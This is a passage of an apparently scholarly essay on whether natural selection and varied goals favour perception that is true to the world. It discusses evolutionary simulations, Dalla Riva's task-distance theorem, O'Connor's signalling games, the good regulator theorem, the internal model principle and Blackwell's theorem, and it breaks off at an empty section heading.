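A generation lasts 100 rounds. In each round, the simulation draws a payoff function from a pool and offers every agent the same 2 to 11 resources. Each agent knows which payoff function applies and works out whether red or green resources are worth more on average under it. The agent then takes a resource of the better colour if one is offered. Its encoding stays fixed from round to round, though its preference between colours can change. After 100 rounds, agents leave copies of themselves in proportion to their total payoff. Each of the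 eleven colour assignments in a copy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of flipping.

The payoff functions are smooth curves with peaks in random places. Berke and colleagues discarded any that only rose or only fell, because an interface strategy tuned to one of those preserves order anyway. They counted an encoding as veridical if all the resources of one colour came before all those of the other. They ran the simulation 1,000 times for each of nine pool sizes, for 1,500 generations each time, and recorded how often the most common encoding at the end was veridical:

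| Payoff functions in the pool | Runs ending with a veridical encoding on top |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 200 | more than half |
| 2,000 | 97% |

The 8% in the first row were mostly accidents. When a payoff function is high near one end, separating good resources from bad can preserve order, for instance with three reds followed by eight greens. With 2,000 payoff functions, by contrast, 82% of the final agents across all the runs divided the resources as evenly as possible, with five on one side and six on the other. Another 11% had the same split, except that the resource at one end had the wrong colour.

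Order-preserving encodings were unlikely to arise by chance, because they make up only 22 of the 2,048 possible encodings, including the two that use a single colour throughout. (Berke and colleagues give 24, apparently because they count those two twice.) Nearly all the starting agents were therefore non-veridical, and so were most mutants, even those with veridical parents.

A second set of simulations used just two payoff functions and varied the overlap between their curves. When the curves overlapped by more than 99%, strict interfaces, which do not preserve order even by accident, emerged in 90% of runs. Veridical encodings won 91% of runs at an overlap of about 50%, and every run at about 10%. Berke and colleagues conclude that two very different tasks can be enough to favor accurate perception, and that people, who have a vast range of goals, probably see the world much as it is.

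These simulations are the kind of model Hoffman and Singh had asked for. Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues report that Mattes reused the code and data in 2026 to study changing environments. Dalla Riva has proved a general theorem behind the simulations, which states that selection favours keeping exactly the distinctions an agent's tasks require.

### Why order wins

The answer depends heavily on the payoff functions being smooth. Berke and colleagues expect that evolution would favour no encoding over any other if neighbouring resources had unrelated payoffs. A symmetry argument shows why preserving order, at least, would give no advantage. If each resource's payoff is independent of its neighbours', renumbering the resources doesn't change the problem. All 462 ways of making five resources red and six green, including the two that preserve order, must therefore do equally well on average.

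The four-state world of Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues provides an exact example. An agent has three tasks: to name the first digit of a two-digit binary number, to name the second, or to say whether the digits differ. Suppose that the tasks are equally common and that the agent can choose its answers afresh for each one. The table gives the best accuracy it can reach:

| States that share a percept | First digit | Second digit | Do they differ? | Average |
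|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 with 01; 10 with 11 | 100% | 50% | 50% | 67% |
| 00, 01 and 10 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 00, 01 and 11 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first encoding suits a specialist but does worst overall. The second and third do equally well, even though only the second preserves numerical order. The third groups 11 with 00 and 01 but leaves out 10. Only an encoding that separates all four states gets everything right. In this world, having many goals creates pressure to keep distinctions but none to preserve order.

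Berke and colleagues defend smooth payoff curves by asking why a creature would perceive a physical dimension that had no systematic connection with its payoffs. Their point seems right for quantities such as salt. But selection favours grouping resources by how similar their payoffs are across all goals, and this reproduces the world's order only where resources that are close together in the world have similar payoffs. If one shuffled the eleven resources and drew smooth payoff curves along the shuffled sequence, the agents would evolve colours that followed the shuffled sequence.

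The goals also have to be varied. If every payoff function peaked in the middle of the range, a creature that saw the middle as one colour and both ends as another would keep winning, even with more than 2,000 functions. A large random pool works because its peaks are spread over the whole range, so no group of resources has high payoffs under most of the goals. With only five functions, the peaks may happen to fall where some interface strategy does well.

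The result for two tasks is less general than it looks. Suppose that resources 2, 3 and 4 pay 5, 10 and 5 for one goal, that resources 5, 6 and 7 pay 5, 10 and 5 for another, and that all other payoffs are zero. These payoff functions don't overlap at all. Under Berke and colleagues' rules for offering resources, the best order-preserving encoding draws its line between 4 and 5:

| Encoding | First goal | Second goal | Average |
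|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 red, 5–11 green | 4.62 | 2.82 | 3.72 |
| 5–7 green, all others red | 2.48 | 5.82 | 4.15 |

The interface strategy wins because it does somewhat worse on the first goal but much better on the second. Veridical encodings probably did so well in the two-task simulations because Berke and colleagues used much broader payoff curves there than in the main set. Two broad curves can overlap by as little as 10% only if their peaks are near opposite ends, and a single line through the middle then suits both. This would also explain why two tasks with an overlap of 50% produced veridical encodings in 91% of runs, while five random tasks, which usually include a pair at least that different, did so in only 12%.

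### How accurate are the winners?

An encoding with two colours can count as veridical even though it carries very little information. The typical winner distinguishes only the lower half of the resource range from the upper half. One of Berke and colleagues' sample payoff functions has the values 0, 2, 10, 15, 19, 20, 19, 15, 10, 2 and 0. If all eleven resources are on offer, an agent that sees 1–5 as red and 6–11 as green chooses green and gets an average payoff of 11. An agent that sees the middle five as green and the rest as red gets 17.6. The veridical agent wins over the full range of goals because its rivals do even worse on other goals, but its regret on this one is still large.

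Berke and colleagues say that the overall pattern doesn't depend on the exact number of colours. But an agent with eleven colours can give each resource quantity its own colour, in any of 39,916,800 ways. Every one of these encodings lets the agent choose perfectly for every goal, since it can work out what each colour is worth. If the colours have a fixed ranking, only two of the encodings follow the order of the quantities, one forwards and one backwards, and selection would not favour those two over the rest. All of the encodings would meet the definition Berke and colleagues use for two colours, because none splits a colour between separate parts of the range. The simulations therefore support the claim that a creature with too few percepts to tell every quantity apart will group neighbouring quantities together, but they don't show that its percepts will stand in the same relations as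 the quantities do.

Real percepts may still preserve order for reasons that the model omits. Berke and colleagues suggest that a single threshold may be easier for a nervous system to implement than several. An ordered scale might also help a creature guess the value of a quantity it has never encountered. Neither advantage exists in the simulations, where every encoding is equally easy to implement and every agent knows the value of each of its colours in advance.

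That knowledge makes the problem much easier. To choose between red and green under 2,000 payoff functions, an agent must know which resources each colour covers and what each resource is worth for the current goal. The simulation supplies both, so evolution only has to find the encoding. Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues show that a good encoding isn't enough without this knowledge. They gave an agent an encoding that separates all four states, let it learn the best answers for one task, and then tested those answers on another. The agent fell short in all six combinations of old and new task because it was still using the answers it had learned for the old one.

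The case is less clear when the world has several physical dimensions. Berke and colleagues argue, without simulating it, that their result still holds as long as tasks far outnumber the agent's perceptual dimensions. If the dimensions outnumber the tasks, each can specialise in one task, and the agent ends up with an interface. This is close to what Singh and Prakash say about grouping payoff functions, so both sides agree that the ratio of tasks to representations matters. But Berke and colleagues assume that perception encodes each physical dimension separately. Singh and Prakash report that in their simulations, when a payoff depended on several aspects of the world and did not simply rise or fall with them, the best percepts mixed those aspects so that they could not be recovered. Their claim is about one payoff function at a time, so the natural test would be a simulation with many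 goals in which perception can mix dimensions freely.

### A different picture for each goal

A defender of interface theory can still avoid the argument by saying that the encoding changes with the goal. Berke and colleagues counter this with *cognitive impenetrability*, the view that what people want or believe doesn't change how things look to them. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, one of two equal lines looks longer, even to people who have measured them and know they are equal. On this view, people can still act differently on the same percept when their goals change, and they can attend to some properties more than others.

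An evolutionary argument also supports accurate perception. A hill that looked steeper to someone with a heavy backpack might save that person a tiring climb. In a flood, the same distortion could make the hill seem safer than it is. Since nobody knows in advance which situation will arise, a perceptual system that distorts what it shows for one purpose is dangerous for others. The vision scientist Alan Gilchrist has compared this to the case for a free press. A government may gain by distorting the news, but then nobody can rely on the news for anything else.

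Psychologists have published hundreds of experiments that seem to contradict impenetrability. In one from 1999, people who wore a heavy backpack judged hills to be steeper. The effect disappeared when later experimenters gave participants another reason for wearing the backpack, which suggests that the original participants had guessed the experiment's purpose. Berke and colleagues think similar mistakes explain many of the other results. Some experimenters overlooked simple visual differences between their stimuli, and others mistook an effect on memory or judgement for an effect on perception. Brian Scholl, one of the four researchers behind the simulations, has defended impenetrability for years.

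There is substantial evidence on the other side. *A goal-centric outlook on learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023) reviews studies in which goals changed how the brain represented the same input. In one, monkeys saw moving coloured dots and had to report either their colour or their direction, and neurons in the prefrontal cortex responded differently depending on the task. In another, people in a brain scanner imagined using objects to anchor a boat or start a fire, and their neural responses reflected both what each object was and how useful it was for the current purpose.

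Most of this is compatible with a fixed encoding, because the prefrontal cortex is far downstream of the eye and an agent with flexible goals has to take its goal into account somewhere before it acts. Molinaro and Collins also cite evidence that goals affect early visual areas, which is harder to reconcile with a fixed encoding, although attention might explain it. In a study of motivated seeing, people judged whether blended images contained more of a face or more of a scene. They earned money for being right, and a bonus if the correct answer was one particular category, regardless of what they had answered. Both their answers and their neural responses leaned towards the bonus category. The goal seems to have distorted the representation itself, though the images were ambiguous and the distortion may have arisen during judgement.

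Singh and Prakash rely on a subtler kind of flexibility, in which we build our visual interface piece by piece as we need it, and attention, which serves fitness, determines where the detail goes. People often fail to notice large changes in a scene, which suggests that they see fine detail only in a small region at a time. But choosing where to look is different from changing how a thing appears once we look at it, and only the second would give the frog a different picture of the same pool for each goal.

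If the frog's percepts change with its goal but its tongue always works the same way, the tongue's signals must differ between fresh, brackish and very salty water, even though the percepts at any one moment need not. The frog avoids this entirely only if its tongue also changes with the goal, so that no part of the frog ever registers all three kinds at once.

A similar assumption appears in the most explicit theory of goal-dependent representation. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, propose that agents group possible experiences by whether they serve the current goal. To someone who only wants to reach the park, all routes there are equivalent. If the person also wants coffee, the routes that pass a café form a separate group. Amir and colleagues contrast these shifting groups with a fixed, accurate model of the world. Yet their agent needs to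 predict how the environment will respond in order to judge how likely a course of action is to produce a given experience. They assume for simplicity that it makes these predictions with a fixed model, so its goals affect only how it sorts them.

### What people do when tasks demand more

Experiments on people can test a further assumption, that creatures with demanding goals actually develop the richer representations that would serve them best. *Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) builds on an experiment by Yeon and Rahnev, in which people briefly saw an array of coloured circles and had to say which of two or four colours was the most common. The earlier results suggested that people kept only the most probable colour when deciding. The new study changed the task over three experiments so that success depended more and more on knowing how probable the other colours were. The model that best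 explained people's choices kept only the most probable colour in the first experiment, the two most probable in the second, and the whole distribution in the third.

People therefore used more of the posterior when the task rewarded it. This fits the idea that demanding tasks produce richer representations, but the change happened when people made their decisions, after their senses had already encoded the circles. The result also suggests that when a crude representation is good enough for an experiment's task, finding one is weak evidence about what people could do if they needed more.

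In *Dynamic Control Under Changing Goals*, Davis, Bramley and colleagues tried to give people a reason to learn what causes what. Someone who understands how a video game works can switch from trying to win to trying to lose, or to collecting only one kind of item, so this knowledge ought to be more useful when goals change. The two experiments varied how much people stood to gain from learning the causal structure of a changing environment. People did not build causal representations. Models using simple reactive rules, which respond to the current situation without representing its causes, fitted their behaviour better.

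This evidence concerns what people learn during an experiment, and natural selection has had far longer to shape the eye. Causal structure is also harder to represent than the order of eleven quantities. Still, these people had changing goals and an incentive to understand their surroundings, and they managed without a full causal model. The agents in Berke and colleagues' simulation couldn't have done the same, because no encoding took any effort to use and an agent could gain on a rival only by having a better one.

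## Which differences in the world must a shared representation keep?

Berke and colleagues simulated only one small world, with eleven quantities and two colours. Dalla Riva asks what happens in general when an agent uses one fixed encoding for a range of tasks. The theory adapts an idea from machine learning, where Jonathan Baxter and Andreas Maurer had studied representations that several tasks share.

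In the model, each world state $w$ has a probability $\pi(w)$. Each task has a weight, which is higher if the task comes up often or matters a lot for fitness. The agent gets a percept and must estimate the current task's payoff in the state that produced it. It knows the task and which states produce each percept, so its best estimate is the average payoff over the states that produce the percept it got. Its error is the squared difference between the estimate and the true payoff, averaged over states and tasks.

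Suppose that a frog's pool has one of four equally likely levels of salinity, and that the frog has two tasks of equal weight:

| Task | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laying eggs | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Feeding | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Two percepts are enough to do either task alone with zero error. A frog that only lays eggs can have one percept for levels 2 and 3 and another for levels 1 and 4. A frog that only feeds can have one for levels 1 and 2 and another for levels 3 and 4.

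### Measuring distance by tasks

How much does it matter if two states share a percept? Dalla Riva's measure is the *task distance*, the average squared difference between the payoffs of the two states:

$$\sigma^2(w,w') = \mathbb{E}_{f}\big[(f(w)-f(w'))^2\big],$$

where the average runs over tasks $f$ according to their weights. Levels 1 and 2 differ by 1 for laying and by 0 for feeding, so their task distance is 1/2. Levels 1 and 3 differ by 1 for both tasks, so theirs is 1. The other pairs work the same way: 1 and 4, 2 and 3, and 3 and 4 are at a distance of 1/2, and 2 and 4 are at a distance of 1.

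The total error of an encoding $p$ is then a sum over merged pairs, meaning pairs of states that share a percept:

$$R(p) = \sum_{\text{merged pairs } \{w,w'\}} \frac{\pi(w)\,\pi(w')}{\pi(C)}\;\sigma^2(w,w').$$

Here $C$ is the group of states that share the pair's percept, and $\pi(C)$ is its total probability. When the agent guesses the average payoff of a group, its mean squared error is the variance of the payoffs in that group. The formula follows because this variance is half the average squared difference between two payoffs drawn independently from the group.

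If the four levels form two groups of two, each merged pair has a coefficient of $\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac14 \div \tfrac12 = \tfrac18$. Grouping 1 with 4 and 2 with 3 therefore costs $\tfrac18\cdot\tfrac12 + \tfrac18\cdot\tfrac12 = \tfrac18$. Some other groupings are:

| Groups | Error in laying | Error in feeding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1,4}, {2,3} | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| {1,2}, {3,4} | 1/4 | 0 | 1/8 |
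| {1,2,3}, {4} | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| {1,3}, {2,4} | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| {1,2}, {3}, {4} | 1/8 | 0 | 1/16 |
| {1}, {2}, {3}, {4} | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Among encodings with two percepts, the two specialist encodings tie for the best result. Grouping 1 with 3 and 2 with 4 is as bad as having a single percept for everything. Only an encoding with four percepts has no error.

### The separation condition

A set of tasks *separates* two states if the task distance between them is greater than zero. This happens exactly when the tasks that give the two states different payoffs have positive total weight.

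The main theorem follows from the error formula. Every term in the sum is zero or positive, so the total is zero only if every merged pair has a task distance of zero. An encoding is therefore free of error if and only if it never merges two states that the tasks separate, which is Dalla Riva's definition of ecological veridicality. States that no task separates form a class, and an agent needs at least one percept for each class to avoid error. The frog has four classes with both tasks and two with only one of them.

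If the tasks separate all the states, any merger produces an error of at least $\pi_{\min}^2\,\delta$, where $\pi_{\min}$ is the probability of the rarest state and $\delta$ is the smallest task distance. For the frog, this bound is $\tfrac1{16}\cdot\tfrac12 = \tfrac1{32}$. The smallest error that any merger produces is twice that.

The theorem establishes only that the best encodings preserve at least the distinctions that the tasks require, although Dalla Riva describes the result as preserving exactly those. An egg-laying frog with four percepts has no more error than one with two, because it can give the same estimate for two different percepts. When Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues checked this with 135 comparisons in their four-state world, splitting a group raised the best attainable score 90 times, left it unchanged 45 times and never lowered it.

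To conclude that agents keep only the differences between classes, we have to assume that they prefer simpler encodings. Dalla Riva's paper on language models measures simplicity by the information in an encoding, and the error-free encoding with the least information has one percept per class. *Beyond Task Success* separately proves a similar result, that grouping states by class gives the coarsest representation sufficient for every task, and that any other sufficient representation subdivides those classes.

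In this model, an agent with a single goal and enough percepts has zero error with either an interface or a fully veridical encoding. The interface has an advantage only if extra percepts carry a penalty or if mutations produce interfaces more often than veridical encodings.

### More tasks, more distinctions

Adding a task can separate states that earlier tasks grouped together, but it can't merge states that are already separate, because a positive task distance stays positive when we average in another task. The number of classes therefore never falls as tasks accumulate. The frog has one class with no tasks, two with egg-laying, and four once it also feeds, and no further task can raise that number.

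Dalla Riva connects this staircase with the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea of the *Umwelt*, the perceptual world specific to a species. A bat and a monkey in the same forest canopy have different tasks, so the theory assigns them different classes. Each animal's perception may be ecologically veridical, although it misses differences that the other animal registers.

But the number of classes depends on exact ties between payoffs, so small changes in payoffs can alter it. If the payoffs for egg-laying at the four levels are 0, 0.9, 1 and 0.1, instead of 0, 1, 1 and 0, no two levels tie and this one task separates all four. Dalla Riva proves that when payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous range, a single task separates every state with certainty. Strictly speaking, then, an agent may need a fully veridical encoding even if it has few goals.

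Ignoring such small differences adds very little error, however. With these payoffs, a frog that groups 1 with 4 and 2 with 3 has an error of 0.0025, while a frog with only one percept has an error of 0.205, so the second percept removes nearly 99% of the error. It is therefore useful to measure how large the task distances are, and the argument from many goals is best read as a claim that varied goals make more of these distances large.

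The example also shows that estimating payoffs can require more percepts than choosing well. If the frog only has to decide whether a pool is worth more than 0.5, two percepts are enough for it to decide correctly every time. *Beyond Task Success* accounts for this by defining a task by its correct answers. Two states are then equivalent if every task has the same correct answer in both, however much their payoffs differ.

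Dalla Riva also estimates how many random tasks are enough to reveal an error, at a chosen level of confidence, in an encoding that merges separated states. This bound grows only a little faster than in proportion to the number of states, provided the smallest task distance and the states' probabilities stay fixed. But the bound is very cautious: for the frog's two tasks and a confidence of 95%, it is about 4,400 tasks, when six are enough, since six draws have a 97% chance of including both kinds.

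### Too few percepts

An agent with fewer percepts than classes has to merge some states that its tasks separate. Its best grouping is the one with the lowest total in the error formula. Finding that grouping resembles the standard statistical problem of sorting data points into a fixed number of clusters so that the points in each cluster are as close together as possible. Here "close" means close in task distance.

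The task weights now matter a great deal. If the frog lays eggs three times as often as it feeds, the grouping {1,4}, {2,3} gives a loss of 1/16, and {1,2}, {3,4} gives a loss of 3/16. A frog with two percepts should then have the interface suited to egg-laying, even though it has two different goals. Dalla Riva gives the example of a bird of prey, which needs to register the movement of its prey more than the texture of stationary objects. Under the theory, such lopsided perception is the best use of limited capacity.

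In the theorem for agents with enough percepts, by contrast, a goal matters if it has any positive weight. An error-free encoding must meet a need that arises once in a thousand tasks as fully as one that arises daily. How much rare goals improve accuracy therefore depends on whether percepts are scarce. The theory takes the number of percepts as given, so whether they are scarce has to be determined by other means.

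### Does selection reach the best encoding?

Even if an encoding is best, evolution may not find it. Dalla Riva's three-step proof assumes that an agent's expected number of offspring falls in proportion to its error and that offspring inherit its encoding with occasional mutations.

The population geneticist George Price's equation splits the change in a population's average trait into an effect of selection and an effect of mutation. Applied to error, it gives

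$$\Delta \bar R = -\frac{T\,\mathrm{Var}(R)}{\bar W} + \text{effect of mutation},$$

where $T$ is the number of tasks per generation, $\mathrm{Var}(R)$ is the variance of error across the population and $\bar W$ is average fitness. Selection therefore lowers the average error as long as some agents have less error than others. But the equation covers only one generation, and mutation can undo the gain.

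Dalla Riva tracks the population over many generations as a list of each encoding's share. Each generation, the list is multiplied by a fixed table of fitnesses and mutation rates, then rescaled so that the shares add up to one. If mutations can eventually lead from any encoding to any other, and the process doesn't run in cycles, a theorem about such tables guarantees that the shares settle into one stable mix, whatever they were at the start. The rarer mutations are, the more of this mix consists of the best encoding and its relabelled versions.

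The last step shows that, over any fixed period, a large enough finite population stays close to this idealised path. With $K$ agents, the random fluctuations are of order $1/\sqrt K$.

If mutations can't connect all the encodings, for instance because some intermediate forms don't survive, the population ends up in the most successful region it can reach, even if there are better encodings elsewhere. Dalla Riva points out that arguments for interface theory face the same limit.

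Even a reachable optimum can lose out to mutation if the advantage is small. Dalla Riva simulated populations of 500 agents with eleven states and eleven percepts. The six families of tasks differed in their smallest task distance:

| Smallest task distance | Agents that kept all eleven states apart |
|---|---|
| about 1.0 | about 63% |
| about 0.22 | about 17% |
| 0.05 or less (four families) | close to none |

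Only about 0.014% of random encodings keep all eleven states apart, so selection had a strong effect where the distances were large. In the other families, the agents merged almost equivalent states with very little loss. Their average error was slightly lower than that of the most veridical population, where mutation spoiled a few encodings and so raised the average. Low error is therefore poor evidence that an agent makes every distinction its tasks require.

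### Distinctions without order

The error formula depends only on which states share a percept. The frog's error is zero for all 24 ways of assigning four shades of grey to the four levels, just as any one-to-one assignment of eleven colours to eleven quantities allows perfect choices. Dalla Riva proves the general result that relabelling the percepts never changes the error, because the agent can relabel its estimates to match. The theorem therefore guarantees that percepts distinguish states, but not that they preserve order, spacing or any other relation between states.

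Dalla Riva presents the theory as a mathematical form of Barton Anderson's objections to interface theory. It captures Anderson's proposal that a percept is veridical if the groups it creates match those from some other way of measuring the world. But it doesn't support his further claim that percepts must rise steadily with the amount of a resource.

The frog's tasks don't contain the order of the four salinity levels, so we can't recover it from the task distances. Level 1 is as close to level 4 as it is to level 2. In task distance, the levels form a ring in which the freshest and saltiest water are neighbors. This is why the two specialist encodings tie, even though {1,2}, {3,4} follows the order of salinity and {1,4}, {2,3} doesn't.

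Two further assumptions would ensure that the representation preserves the order of the levels. The first is that the task distance between two levels depends only on how many steps apart they are, and grows with every step. The second is that all levels are equally likely. An agent with too few percepts to give each level its own would then do best to group the levels in unbroken stretches. A group of any given size reduces performance least when its members are consecutive, because the gaps between them are then as small as possible, and the scale can be divided into consecutive groups of any sizes.

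This still allows the percepts to come in any order. Their order begins to matter if they lie on a scale of their own and the nervous system sometimes mistakes one for its neighbour. When such mistakes are rare, they add an error roughly proportional to the sum of the task distances between neighbouring percepts. If task distance grows with every step between levels, that sum is smallest only when the percepts follow the order of the levels or its reverse. Both assumptions are necessary. With the frog's two tasks, eight of the 24 arrangements do equally well under such noise, and six of those, including 4, 1, 2, 3, break the order of salinity.

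### Grouping by what to do

*Evolving Perceptual Categories* (O'Connor, 2014) presents an earlier model that shows where the assumption about tasks might come from. The model is a game in which a sender observes a state and sends a signal, and a receiver picks an act in response. Each act suits one state perfectly, and its payoff falls as the actual state gets further from that one. When the game represents a single animal, the state is a condition of the outside world, the signal is the animal's percept, and the act is its response.

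When there are fewer signals than states, the best strategy assigns each state to the signal whose act suits it best. The resulting categories have no gaps, so if two levels of ripeness belong to a category, every level between them does too. Gerhard Jäger showed that evolution tends to settle on such categories. Elliott Wagner later found exceptions, though they seem to become less likely as the number of states grows.

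The model has only one game, but one can treat each act as a separate task in Dalla Riva's sense. Take four levels and four acts, and let each act lose one unit of payoff for every step between its ideal level and the true one. Levels one, two and three steps apart then have task distances of 1, 3 and 5, so task distance grows with every step. The tie between the two specialist encodings disappears:

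| Groups | Frog's two tasks | Four acts |
|---|---|---|
| {1,2}, {3,4} | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| {1,4}, {2,3} | 1/8 | 3/4 |
| {1,3}, {2,4} | 1/4 | 3/4 |

O'Connor warns against taking this result as support for accurate perception. The game places similar states close together, but similarity affects the outcome only through the payoffs. If two completely different states call for the same acts with the same results, the model has to treat them as the same state. It therefore predicts that organisms group states for which similar actions work, whether or not the states are alike. In *Games and Kinds*, O'Connor (2016) extends the point to language, arguing that words can help people act successfully without picking out things that share a cluster of properties.

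O'Connor thinks similar things often call for similar actions. For example, a vervet monkey should respond the same way to a leopard 20 feet away as to one 21 feet away. Hoffman's conclusion requires the assumption that payoffs have little to do with the world's structure, and O'Connor therefore finds this assumption unwarranted.

The reverse is less reliable, since very different things can also require the same action. If one escape route works against both leopards and human hunters, a vervet can put them in the same category. Similarly, surfaces that reflect light in nearly the same way look the same colour to us, but so do some that reflect it quite differently.

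Differences of this second kind are the ones that can start to matter when an agent has further goals. Suppose leopards climb trees and hunters don't. A vervet that also has to decide whether a branch is safe then needs to tell them apart, and by Dalla Riva's theorem any shared encoding that merges them must lead to some error.

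## What must be stored before the goal is known?

An agent often gathers information before it knows its goal. By the time it learns the goal, the evidence may no longer be available, so the agent has to rely on what it stored. Most evidence also leaves the state of the world uncertain, so the agent has to decide how much of that uncertainty to remember.

Researchers who think that a successful agent must have a model of the world often cite a theorem from cybernetics that proves much less than its title suggests. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) claimed that good regulation requires a model, and that a successful and efficient brain must therefore learn by forming models of its environment. People still accept the claim in the title. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), for example, criticises arguments for machine consciousness but fully accepts that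 regulation needs internal models.

### What Conant and Ashby proved

In Conant and Ashby's set-up, a system has a state, a regulator responds with an action, and the two together determine an outcome. The regulator succeeds if it makes the outcome's *entropy*, a measure of unpredictability, as low as possible. For example, a stairwell lamp might light when its two switches are in different positions. Someone upstairs sets one switch at random, and the regulator sets the other. If the regulator copies the upstairs switch, the lamp always stays off, so the outcome has zero entropy.

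An optimal regulator produces exactly one outcome in each state. If it sometimes produced one outcome and sometimes another in the same state, it could make outcomes more predictable by shifting towards whichever was already more common overall, so it would not be optimal. Several actions may lead to a state's outcome, but Conant and Ashby regard random choice among them as unnecessary complexity. In the simplest optimal regulator, the action is therefore a deterministic function of the state, $a = h(w)$.

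That function is all they mean by a model. The regulator that copies a switch therefore counts as a model, although it only passes on what it receives, and so does a regulator that ignores the system. Thobani's *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* describes a golf green sloped so that the ball always ends up in the hole. The simplest regulator holds the putter at an arbitrary angle, say 63 degrees, wherever the hole is. This constant angle is still a function of the hole's position, so by this definition the putter models the hole.

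Conant and Ashby concede that some optimal regulators are not models, though they call these "unnecessarily complex", so the "every" in their title is wrong. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, adds that their proof assumes the regulator knows the system's state perfectly, so it has nothing to work out. Defining success as low entropy is also strange, because a predictable outcome can be a bad one. A commenter on Wentworth's post describes a regulator that can't reliably keep the streets clean, so it lets them fill with rubbish every day to make the outcome predictable.

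### The internal model principle

Control engineers have a more rigorous result from the 1970s, the *internal model principle*. Its classic form applies to linear systems (Ruffini, 2025, *The Algorithmic Regulator*). In these systems, a controller that perfectly cancels a given class of disturbances, and keeps doing so if the system changes slightly, must contain a copy of the process that generates them.

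Suppose a room steadily loses heat and needs five units of heating to stay at 20 degrees. A controller that supplies five units for each degree of error will settle at 19 degrees, because at 20 it would supply nothing. An *integrator* fixes this by adding up past errors. Once the error reaches zero, the total stops changing and the controller keeps supplying the same heat. The total copies the disturbance, here the heat loss, in the sense that both stay constant unless something changes them. If the disturbance instead rises and falls in a regular wave, the controller needs an oscillator.

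The copy covers only the source of the disturbances, not the room. The principle also applies only when regulation is perfect. An ordinary on/off thermostat has no integrator and doesn't need one, because it lets the temperature drift within a band.

Thobani examines a version that also covers nonlinear systems. In this version, a controller has an internal model if its states follow a rule of their own and match the states of the disturbance one to one. A bicycle's suspension spring can meet this definition, since its length matches the height of the ground under the wheel. But the spring only responds to the ground it is on, and nobody could use it to simulate the ground ahead. Thobani concludes that a genuine model has to make predictions that an agent can use.

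Neither theorem involves more than one goal. The golfer only wants the ball in the hole, and the heater has a fixed target.

### Comparing sources of information

The statistician David Blackwell studied when one source of information is at least as good as another for every possible decision, which is closer to the problem of flexible goals. According to Blackwell's theorem, this happens exactly when one could reproduce the second source's signals by adding noise to the first source's signals, without looking at the world again.

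Suppose one weather forecaster is right 90% of the time, whether or not it rains. Another repeats the first one's forecasts over a bad telephone line that reverses one in eight of them, and so is right 80% of the time. The first forecaster is at least as useful for any decision that depends on the weather. But many pairs of sources can't be ranked this way. One forecaster might predict rain on every rainy day and on half the dry ones, while another never predicts rain on a dry day but misses half the rainy ones. Someone whose hay would rot in the rain would do better with the first, and someone who would lose a fortune by cancelling an event needlessly would do better with the second. Blackwell's ordering is therefore only partial, as *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes.

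In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) proved that a degraded copy is never better, but proved the converse only for two possible states. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) proves the full equivalence for any finite number of states.

An agent's memory usually loses some information about its observations. How much can it lose without making any decision worse? Blackwell's 1951 paper shows that an agent can replace an observation with the posterior it supports, starting from equal prior probabilities, and lose nothing useful for any decision. The paper's theorem implies that an agent that might face any decision must store at least the information in the posterior. Wentworth's repair of the good regulator theorem identifies a smaller range of decisions that is enough to require this, and makes explicit that the agent stores its information before it learns its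 goal.

### Wentworth's repair

Suppose an observer studies the sky and the barometer one evening and leaves a note for a colleague. In the morning, the colleague learns what needs to be decided and must decide using only the note. The note represents the agent's memory, and the decision represents a task, which Wentworth calls a *game*.

If the evening's observation was $o$ and the game turns out to be $g$, the expected payoff of an action $a$ is

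$$\sum_w P(w \mid o)\, f_g(a,w).$$

The observation affects this sum only through the posterior. A red sky with a steady barometer and a grey sky with a falling one might both make rain 70% likely. The same actions are then best in every game after either observation, so the note doesn't have to record which one occurred. This requires the payoffs to depend on the weather and not on the observation itself. If a game rewarded remembering the colour of the sky, the note would have to include that too.

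Different posteriors may or may not need different notes, depending on the games:

| Morning's game | 60% chance of rain | 70% chance of rain |
|---|---|---|
| Guess whether it will rain | Guess rain | Guess rain |
| Take an umbrella if rain is more than 30% likely | Take it | Take it |
| Buy a ticket for 65 that pays 100 if it rains | Decline (it would lose 5 on average) | Buy (it gains 5 on average) |

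A note that reads "rain likely" is good enough for the first two games but useless for the third. If the two forecasts are equally common, the colleague's best estimate of the chance of rain is 65%. The ticket is worth exactly its price at that chance, so the colleague gains nothing on average. With separate notes for 60% and 70%, the average gain would be 2.5.

Wentworth calls a set of games sufficiently rich if, for any two different posteriors, at least one game has no action that is optimal under both. Tickets like the one above would suffice if there were one for every world state at every price. Two different posteriors must assign different probabilities to at least one state, and a ticket on that state priced between the two probabilities is worth buying under one posterior but not the other.

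The rest of the proof is short. The colleague can respond differently in the same game only if the note is different, so optimal play requires a different note for each posterior. The smallest memory that allows optimal play has no unused distinctions, so it has the same note for every observation that leads to the same posterior. Notes and posteriors therefore match one to one:

$$m(o) = m(o') \iff P(w \mid o) = P(w \mid o') \text{ for every } w.$$

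This theorem goes beyond the results on percepts, because it shows that an agent with enough goals must keep the right probabilities as well as the right distinctions. But as with percepts, the labels are arbitrary. The note could even be a list of instructions, such as "guess rain, take the umbrella, buy any ticket that costs less than 70". If the games are rich, a complete list of plans contains the same information as the posterior, so the theorem can't be used to tell whether an agent stores beliefs or plans. Wentworth treats the question of when a memory's structure matches the world's as separate, and the later theory of natural latents is relevant to it.

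The note also contains only part of what the two people need to know. The observer has to understand how skies and barometers relate to rain, and the colleague has to know the payoffs. A broader definition of the memory can include more of this knowledge. In one reader's summary, a neural network's training data is the first round of information, its weights are the memory, and each new input is the second round, so the memory includes whatever the network has learned.

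### Testing the four conditions

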